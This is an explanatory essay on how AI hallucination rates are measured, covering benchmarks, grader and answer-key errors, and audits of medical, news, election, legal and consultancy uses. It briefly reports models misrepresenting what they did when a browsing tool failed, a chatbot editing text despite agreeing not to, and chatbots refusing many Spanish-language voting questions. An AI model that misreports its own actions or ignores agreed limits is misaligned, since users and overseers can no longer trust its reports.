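The rate can rise because a model has learned something. Suppose Sonnet 5 learned the answers to 100 of the 266 questions it declined. It would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from 50% (265 wrong answers out of 531 questions) to 61% (265 out of 431).

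In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was also the highest, at 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those errors make up roughly 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, and that share is its hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, was third at 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was not in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest net score, 44, in Artificial Analysis's results on the older set of questions. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller than LFM3-1.7B, had the lowest hallucination rate on that set, 1%. A small model can reach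 such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

These figures are easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but that rate covers only the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. The same article puts Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so the rate applies to at most 55% of questions, and Carbon answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Its accuracy is probably no higher than about 66%, because a higher accuracy would have given it a top-three net score.

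For every 100 questions, Fable gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Carbon gives between 45 and 66 right answers and about 2 wrong ones, and leaves most of the rest unanswered. If one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Fable is the better choice. Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer outweighs between 1.3 and 3.5 right ones, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Someone checking drug doses would probably prefer Carbon, while Fable is probably better for finding leads to check later.

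Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the overall ranking of models, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model at the top of the table can lose points by answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise. The net score doesn't have this problem, because an extra right answer always raises it.

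The rate may also change a lot when the number of false answers changes little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so wrong answers increased only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net score stayed level. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so its answers to about 2% of them were neither right nor wrong. These were presumably partial answers, which the formula includes in the total but doesn't count as errors.

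When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, at 28%. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place overall with a rate of 88%, as The Decoder reported. A year later, Google's best rate is 4%, for Carbon. Gemini 3 Pro abstained or gave a partial answer on 12% of the questions it failed to get right, and Carbon does so on 96%. The questions changed in the meantime, but the main difference is that Carbon declines to answer where Gemini 3 Pro guessed.

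### What other tests count

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is similar to AA-Omniscience. Developers usually run it without search, because most of the answers are easy to find online. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* describes how a judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often publish only the percentage correct. Readers can't calculate a hallucination rate from that figure unless they also know how many questions the model did not attempt.

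The test also has an F-score, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* and *w* as before, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+c+w}$$

The F-score gives cautious models some credit. Suppose one model answers 40% of the questions correctly and the rest wrongly, while another answers 38% correctly and 22% wrongly and declines the other 40%. Their F-scores are 40% and 47.5%. But the F-score still encourages guessing, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The second model would therefore gain by answering any question it had more than about a 24% chance of getting right.

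The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model receives a document and must summarise it using only its contents. A classifier trained by Vectara then estimates whether the document supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as unsupported, excluding refusals. The test therefore measures in-context hallucination and doesn't check facts about the world.

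Voss quotes July 2026 rates from this leaderboard of 7% for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Decoder reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AA-Omniscience. The two Gemini figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The 3.3% is the share of summaries with unsupported content when the model has the source in its context. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the recall questions the model failed to get right.

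A third type of test asks for a long answer, such as a biography. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits each biography into short claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Other tests check claims with a web search. The result is a percentage of claims, which can be very different from the percentage of answers that contain an error. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with 20 claims each, and 100 of the 2,000 claims are false. The rate per claim is 5%, but the share of biographies with an error could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false claims are in five of them, to 100%, if each has one.

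The hallucination rate also depends on how software splits the text into claims. "She was born in Paris in 1931" could be one claim or two. If only the year is wrong, the sentence is entirely false when counted as one claim and half true when counted as two.

| | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA | Vectara's test | Tests of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One short answer | One short answer | One summary | Usually one claim |
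| Search by the model | No | Usually no | No, the document is supplied | Varies |
| Abstentions | Part of the total in the hallucination rate | A separate category that earns no credit | Left out of the rate | Often left out |
| Grader | A judge model with an answer key | A judge model with an answer key | A trained classifier | A judge model with Wikipedia or web results |

### Mistakes by the grader

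Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when a model makes few. If *r* is the true share of bad answers, *s* the share of bad answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$r\,s+(1-r)\,f$$

If the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones, a model that is wrong 30% of the time has a measured rate of 29.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. But the measured rate for a model that is wrong 2% of the time is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged answers are good.

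Evaluators can estimate *s* and *f* by having people grade a sample, then solve the formula for *r*. They would need separate estimates for each model, because a judge may reject answers written in one model's style more often than those in another's. In Naboulsi's hand-checked sample of citations, missed fabrications and false alarms roughly cancelled out, so the total could be about right even though the automatic process misjudged many individual citations.

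Artificial Analysis guards against judge errors in its other tests. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the judges' bias towards answers from their own model family. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, ordinary code changes a fail to a pass when a number clearly matches the answer key. The code can't overturn a pass, so it doesn't protect against a judge that is too lenient.

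A judge also needs the right evidence to catch a hallucination. Under the instructions for AA-Briefcase, the judge must check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but must not fail them because it can't confirm what the sources contain. An invented reference with a plausible title could therefore pass. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a stricter legal test, the judges compare each finished document with the files supplied for the task, and a material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every other criterion.

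### Mistakes in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for giving the correct answer and gains one for repeating the mistake. When OpenAI released SimpleQA, it estimated that about 3% of the questions, or about 130, had real problems, such as ambiguous wording or websites that disagreed about the answer.

Even a few mistakes in the answer key matter when a model's error rate is low. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon was marked wrong on at most about 70. If the key were wrong on 1% of the questions and Carbon answered all 30 of those correctly, they would make up over 40% of its recorded errors. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody has published an error rate for this key.

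Chance also affects the result, because Artificial Analysis asks each question only once. With so few errors, Carbon's rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, even if the key and the judge are perfect. The test can't establish whether Carbon or Argon hallucinates less.

### Hard questions and old questions

Test writers tend to choose questions that models get wrong, since a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them. For most of SimpleQA, OpenAI accepted a question only if it made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The error rate on such a test depends partly on how hard the writers tried to find difficult questions.

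Tests also become saturated as models improve, meaning that the leading models answer nearly every question correctly. A large share of the remaining errors may then come from the answer key or the judge. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed.

This affects some rates more than others. A model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right, get 150 wrong and decline 250. If the testers then drop 400 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 33%. Wrong answers rise from 15% to 25% of all questions, and from 20% to 43% of attempts. But Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate stays at 37.5%, because its formula leaves out correct answers. This is an advantage of the formula, which otherwise makes accurate models look bad.

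Because the questions changed, Fable 5.1's 67% accuracy on the old ones is not directly comparable to Fable 5.2's 79% on the new ones. The improvement is probably real, though, since the change made the test harder for most models.

Another risk is that published questions end up in a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memorised answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Memorised answers therefore don't seem to explain the results so far.

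### From a test to an everyday answer

Voss puts rates from different tests on a single scale, from 3% to 7% for summaries, to about 22% for Grok 4.2 on open questions, to above 60% in some clinical and legal studies. Voss takes this as evidence that harder tasks produce more hallucinations. That may well be true, but we can't conclude it from these rates, because the denominator changes along with the task. The first figures are percentages of summaries. The 22% comes from AA-Omniscience data, so it is probably a percentage of the questions that Grok failed to answer correctly, although Voss presents it as a percentage of all questions.

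Comparing rates is safer within one test, with the same version of the questions, the same access to search and the same grader. Even then, it helps to know the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. All three rates for Sonnet 5 can be calculated from those percentages, while a single published rate is seldom enough to calculate the others.

None of these rates is the chance that an everyday answer is wrong, because most people don't ask mainly about obscure facts and many products search the web before answering. If 5% of someone's questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, and the model got all the others right, Sonnet 5's error rate of 26.5% on the hard ones would make about 1.3% of all its answers wrong. A specialist who asked only hard questions would get wrong answers 26.5% of the time. An everyday rate therefore has to be measured on the questions people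 actually ask, which is why some developers also measure errors in real conversations.

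## Error rates in products and workplaces

Evidence about errors in everyday use comes from samples of users' questions, audits that test a product on a fixed list of questions, and counts of incidents. A representative sample can estimate how often users encounter an error. An audit gives an error rate only for the questions the auditor chose, which may be harder or easier than the ones users usually ask. A count of incidents can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people have written with the same tools without incident.

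### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

For its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had four models with web browsing answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model, which could also search the web, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The results come from the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

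| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The fast model is the successor to GPT-4o, and the reasoning model is the successor to o3. The reasoning model's share of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of answers with a major error was 78% lower.

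A model can make fewer errors just by saying less, so the last column matters. By these figures, an average o3 answer contained about 1.1 incorrect claims and an average answer from the GPT-5 reasoning model about 0.3, while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. Brevity therefore explains little of that improvement. It explains more of the improvement in the fast model, which made about 38% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but also 13% fewer correct ones.

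OpenAI had people check the claims independently, and they agreed with the judge 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even if so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims leaves the absolute rates uncertain, especially the reasoning model's 4.5%, because false alarms distort low rates the most. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same judge graded all of them. A constant rate of false alarms would make the relative improvement look smaller than it was.

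The same GPT-5 reasoning model did far worse on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. Without web access it answered 40% of the questions wrongly, only slightly better than o3's 46%. Browsing only partly explains its low error rate in ordinary conversations, because on open-ended questions about people, places and concepts it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not it could browse. OpenAI had concentrated on reducing errors in answers of that type. The model evidently improved much more at writing long answers about fairly well-documented subjects than at recalling isolated facts.

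Products that search the web can also misreport what they did when the search fails. OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then measured how often the model's answers misrepresented what it had done. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for the GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

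These models are now more than a year old. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the launch page for two of their successors, describes GPT-6 Astra's factuality as state of the art. However, two later system cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), report a hallucination test that uses cases users flagged. People flag answers mostly when something has gone wrong, so these cases should be harder than ordinary traffic, and a rate measured on them can't be added to the series that began with GPT-5.

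### Summaries of hospital records

In a hospital, the model usually has to summarise documents already in the patient's file. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such tool, built into Epic's record software, across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint.

The researchers gathered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and checked them. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

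The average summary covered in Yesil Science's article contained about 60 facts, and the detector flagged seven of them as hallucinations. Unless the errors were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained at least one. The article's title could suggest that only about one in eight did.

Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated but does not give the detector's definition of fabrication. A detector might flag a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the record, a dose that differs from the record, or a condition that has since resolved. Only the diagnosis would be an outright invention, but all three errors could harm a patient.

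The detector's accuracy is also uncertain. It agreed with the physicians on 286 of 295 facts. If the same proportion held for the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and about 15% if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries is also a very small sample, so one unusual patient could change the result.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. This would cause omissions more directly than inventions, though it could also leave a summary out of date. The researchers also compared 385 summaries with a second version produced by the tool, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Both versions can be accurate even when they differ, but a physician who reads only one may miss something in the other.

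Other medical studies have found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from generated clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of those could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes came from 18 experimental setups, not from routine use.

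The rate for the Epic tool is eight times as high. This is more likely due to differences in the task, the model, the definition or the checker than to counting facts instead of sentences, which usually lowers a rate.

A broad definition of hallucination can also include errors that few people would call inventions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool for primary care in Africa and counted any "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" as hallucinated. Evaluators found such information in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%. In 14 of these, the tool had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In eight others, it misjudged a measurement. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, for instance, without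 allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The study classed another eight as contradicting the clinician's notes. In its example, the response stated that a patient showed no signs of dehydration, but the notes did not mention hydration at all. This is better described as an unsupported statement than as a contradiction, and it is closer to the usual meaning of hallucination than the errors in the first two groups. The evaluators' comments on the remaining 20 were not clear enough to classify the errors.

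*Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, reports that Stanford physicians who received generated discharge summaries every day found some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations. That is encouraging, but their feedback includes only the errors they noticed.

### Answers about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to ASIS International, professional journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor problem in 81%.

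Neither figure is a hallucination rate. According to the EBU (2025), 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. An answer with every fact right can still fail on sourcing if it names no source.

The EBU and BBC report that Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Much of the overall figure therefore reflects how Gemini handled attribution in 2025.

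Major accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, but that category includes both hallucinated details and outdated information. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* gives an example of an outdated answer: ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope months after his death. Gemini misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes, an error that a newer source would not necessarily have prevented. The share of answers containing a major fabrication is therefore at most 20% and could be much lower.

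The BBC had run a similar test earlier that year. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% on the comparable BBC questions. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be useful because companies replace these models every few months.

NewsGuard, which also monitors chatbots' answers about the news, found a change in the opposite direction. Ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of its prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The two results are compatible because a chatbot can get better at answering ordinary news questions while becoming more likely to repeat a falsehood it finds online.

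### Answers about voting

A wrong polling date can make someone miss the chance to vote, so several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest of these audits, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. Researchers took common questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

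In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Graders judged that 5.9% of these answers, or just over 40% of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Across all topics, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either such an error or a misleading claim.

The 13.9% rate comes only from voting questions in the October sample, not from all 151,872 answers the audit had collected by then. Readers can therefore infer little about the rate's precision from the audit's size.

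Error rates on voting questions differed widely between products. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% therefore doesn't indicate how often users of a particular product were likely to see such answers.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison found similar answers on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

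In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. The wrong dates could have come from an old web page, a different election or the model's weights alone. The published error rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, auditors would have to record what each product retrieved and check it for the wrong date.

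Refusals complicate the comparison between languages. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked four questions in both Spanish and English. In Spanish, 32% of the replies about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English. These replies leave Spanish-speaking voters with less help, though they don't mislead anyone about a date. Only 15% of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

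The sources also varied with the question. When the researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. A partisan source makes an answer less trustworthy, but it doesn't mean the model invented anything.

In May 2026, Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots' answers, reported that nearly 36% of the election answers it examined from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). That is seven times the rate of clear factual errors in the other audit. But the two audits used different questions, products and standards, and a long answer about a candidate's record has more chances to contain an error than a short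 answer about a deadline. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this is an even weaker measure of hallucination because it counts more than factual errors.

The accuracy of language models' answers about elections appears to be improving. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that human testers in 2024 rated about half of the answers they saw as inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was rising but that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. The 2024 test used different questions and older models, so comparing error rates across the two studies would not measure the improvement.

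### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents that cite court cases invented by a chatbot. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. In 2023 two lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side isn't normally enough for inclusion, but the database includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. Most entries involve fake citations, but there are also categories for false quotations and misrepresented real cases.

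Charlotin's list contained 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. Charlotin added about four cases a day between July 2025 and May 2026, and about five a day between May and October 2026.

This growth does not show that models have become less reliable. If lawyers file three times as many documents written with AI and the share containing a fake case falls by half, the number of documents with a fake case still rises by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch more of them. Charlotin may also add older decisions, so a new entry isn't necessarily a recent mistake.

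The total also doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, that lawyers withdrew before a ruling, or that courts chose not to mention. Charlotin told NPR that there were probably "many, many, many more". The American share, about 68%, may partly reflect how many decisions US courts publish and how easy they are to search.

The list shows that invented citations have reached courts in well over a thousand proceedings, which is a minimum, and that they were still appearing more than three years after *Mata* became widely known. The individual decisions also show what kinds of error got through and how courts responded, with outcomes ranging from a fine to a dismissed appeal. The total does not measure carelessness in the legal profession, because it includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. Even research tools that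 retrieve real cases can produce false statements about the law.

### Consultancy reports with false sources

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report in October 2025 on how businesses use AI agents. It removed the report from its websites in 2026 after GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found errors throughout. The report made false claims about the use of AI at UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, and all the organisations named disputed the claims.

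GPTZero also checked the report's 45 citations. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, only five pointed accurately to real sources, and 40 had fake titles. Enterprise DNA reports that 28 of the citations referred to real sources with a paraphrased title and some invented parts, so most of the 40 faulty citations had a real source behind them. A reader might still find these sources, but would need to open them to learn whether they supported the claims.

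GPTZero attributes the errors to AI and suspects careless use of AI search. This is reasonable, but GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings. The evidence that the claims were false is stronger than the evidence about how they got into the report. KPMG said it was investigating and expects staff to validate content and verify sources, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

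A month before KPMG's withdrawal, EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes that appeared to contain fake footnotes. GPTZero found invented citations in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). In Australia, a researcher found hallucinations in a $290,000 report that Deloitte wrote for the government (Paoli, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, 2025).

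These cases don't give an error rate for the industry, because nobody drew a random sample of consultancy reports. They do show that invented material can pass through large firms with formal review and reach clients. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations". People and AI systems trust reports from well-known firms, so they may repeat the false claims and cite a real document as the source.

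### What the settings have in common

Many of the documented errors concern facts that few sources record. A registration deadline for one congressional district appears in far fewer places than the date of the election, and a little-known court decision appears in fewer still. The theory of rare facts predicts such errors when a model answers from its weights. Retrieval can help, but only if the software finds the right page and the page is current. The hospital tool had a different problem. The relevant facts were in the patient's file, but the tool read only a small part of it.

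Court filings and consultancy reports have to cite sources, so the people writing them are likely to ask a model for references. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for at least two citations roughly doubled the rate of fabrication in post-trained models. The workplace cases are not direct tests of this effect, but it would help explain why invented references appear so often in these documents, even though ordinary conversations now contain fewer errors.

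Checking determines how many of the model's mistakes reach a patient, a client or a judge, though not how often the model makes them. In the survey by Bodanki and colleagues, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the Epic tool's output with little verification, although the detector had flagged about one fact in eight.

*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health that tested how well physicians corrected AI-drafted summaries. A generative tool in Epic's software summarised 100 hospital stays. Resident physicians changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the ones that had begun as AI drafts. The editing rate was low partly because the residents had missed errors.

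A check also has to use a source other than the model that generated the claim. When the court and the opposing lawyers in *Mata* questioned the six cases, the two lawyers who had cited them submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated those as well, and they contained more false citations.

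## What it means that generation is stateless

ChatGPT could produce "copies" of the invented decisions in *Mata* because it wrote their text the same way it had written their names, without retrieving anything from a file. People often explain such errors by saying that language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one use to the next unless the text is supplied again. Models are stateless in this sense, but people often use the word for two other limitations too, which are more relevant to invented court cases.

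A call is a single request in which software sends a context to the model and gets an answer back. The weights stay as training left them, so the answer to call number *k* depends only on the weights and on the context of that call:

$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_k)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, $c_k$ for the context and $y_k$ for the randomly drawn answer. The formula has no term for earlier calls. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the origins of models' data, also distinguishes training data, which change the weights, from users' questions, which do not.

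### Three calls in two chats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and gets the answer 3 July. For this first call, the software sends the model the operator's instructions and the question. The user objects that the birthday is in autumn and asks for another try. For the second call, the software sends the instructions and the question again, followed by the answer "3 July" and the user's correction. The model can now avoid summer dates because the correction is in its context.

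The next day, the user opens a new chat and asks the original question. The correction did not change the weights and is not in the new chat. The context is identical to that of the first call, so 3 July is exactly as likely as it was then. A product with a memory feature could add the correction to the context, and the company could change the weights by training a later model on the conversation.

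Developers can resend the conversation with each request or leave this to the provider. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Its sample code requests a joke, adds the joke to a list called "history" and sends the whole list with a request for another. OpenAI can also store the history on its servers, but it still bills developers for all the earlier text as input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar option, still in beta, that deletes a stored conversation within an hour of its last use. Even when the provider stores the conversation, the model still needs it in its context.

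A model can lose some information even between two calls in the same chat. Standard chat interfaces discard a reasoning model's intermediate steps after each answer, according to *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026). This is a design choice, since OpenAI's guide shows developers how to send the steps back in encrypted form.

This loss matters when a chatbot hosts a game of Hangman and must choose a secret word. Suppose the player sees the pattern ?a?e, which fits both "cake" and "game", and guesses M. The right reply depends on which word the model chose. If that word appeared only in the discarded reasoning, the model has the same context whether it chose "cake" or "game", and therefore the same probabilities for its reply. Baldelli and colleagues use this argument to prove that a model working only from the public chat can't guarantee answers that fit a fixed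 secret while the chat still leaves more than one word possible. They also document the failure in late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Models became consistent again when the researchers gave them private notes and added these to the context of every later call.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A program that always chose "cake" would play consistently without any memory. A stateless model can recompute anything that follows from its weights and the resent text, but it cannot recover a random choice from an earlier call if that choice isn't in the context.

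### Missing sources and missing labels

The weights can hold a fact without any usable record of its source. Hohensinner and colleagues write that a model's parameters "do not link back to the training data by default". This problem is separate from statelessness. If the weights changed after every conversation, the model could keep the user's correction about the birthday and still have no record of who made it.

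The context also doesn't show which statements somebody has checked. Chat software labels messages as coming from the user or the assistant, but Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, because developers can write such messages themselves. Even an accurate label would be the same for a guess as for a date copied from a birth register. In the birthday example, only the user's objection marks "3 July" as wrong. Without it, the date would stay in the context and look like an established fact.

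Strictly speaking, statelessness means only that nothing carries over between calls. Related problems, such as the model's inability to trace a fact to its source, need their own remedies. Saving notes between chats, for example, would preserve a user's correction but wouldn't show which web page the model learned a fact from.

### Asking for a source afterwards

If the user accepts a date and then asks where it came from, the new call contains the question, the date and the request for a source. The model has no record from when it wrote the date, so it generates the reference as new text, just as it generated the date. It may be likely to produce a real title if the training text often linked that title to the subject.

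*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which up to 91.4% of the references that chatbots gave from their weights were hallucinated. Of the genuine references, 24% to 46% had attribution errors. Those chatbots are old now, but a model without retrieval still has to extrapolate a citation from what it learned in pretraining or hallucinate one, as *MedCite* (2025) explains.

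Even when the source is in the context, a citation may not show where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked models questions with retrieved passages, then replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have taken it from its weights. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers included a citation, about the same share as among answers that did come from the passages.

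The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the date in the passage and the one it had learned, and included an objection to the source. A model can therefore sometimes detect a conflict between its context and its weights. When the two agree, as they usually do outside such an experiment, a reader can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

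People can also remember a fact but forget where they learned it. Psychologists call memory for a fact's origin "source memory". In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, they were more likely to judge those names famous than similar names they hadn't read, because the names were familiar and they had forgotten why. Somewhat similarly, familiar names made Claude 3.5 Haiku less likely to decline a question.

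People who forget a source may also reconstruct a plausible one, but they can often remember looking something up, or at least realise that they don't know where they read it. A language model has no comparable memory of its pretraining, which changed its weights without leaving a separate record of each document.

### Whether statelessness causes hallucinations

In *The Illusion of Persistence*, the blogger robertwmartin blames hallucinations on "the lack of statefulness". The essay describes a chatbot that agreed to make no edits until told to, then started editing at once. The next day, the chatbot said that it could not reliably keep track of conditions, even within one chat. This explanation is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates explanations of itself in the same way as its other answers. The instruction was also part of the same chat, so the software would normally have sent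 it to the model again. If so, the model had the instruction in its context and failed to follow it.

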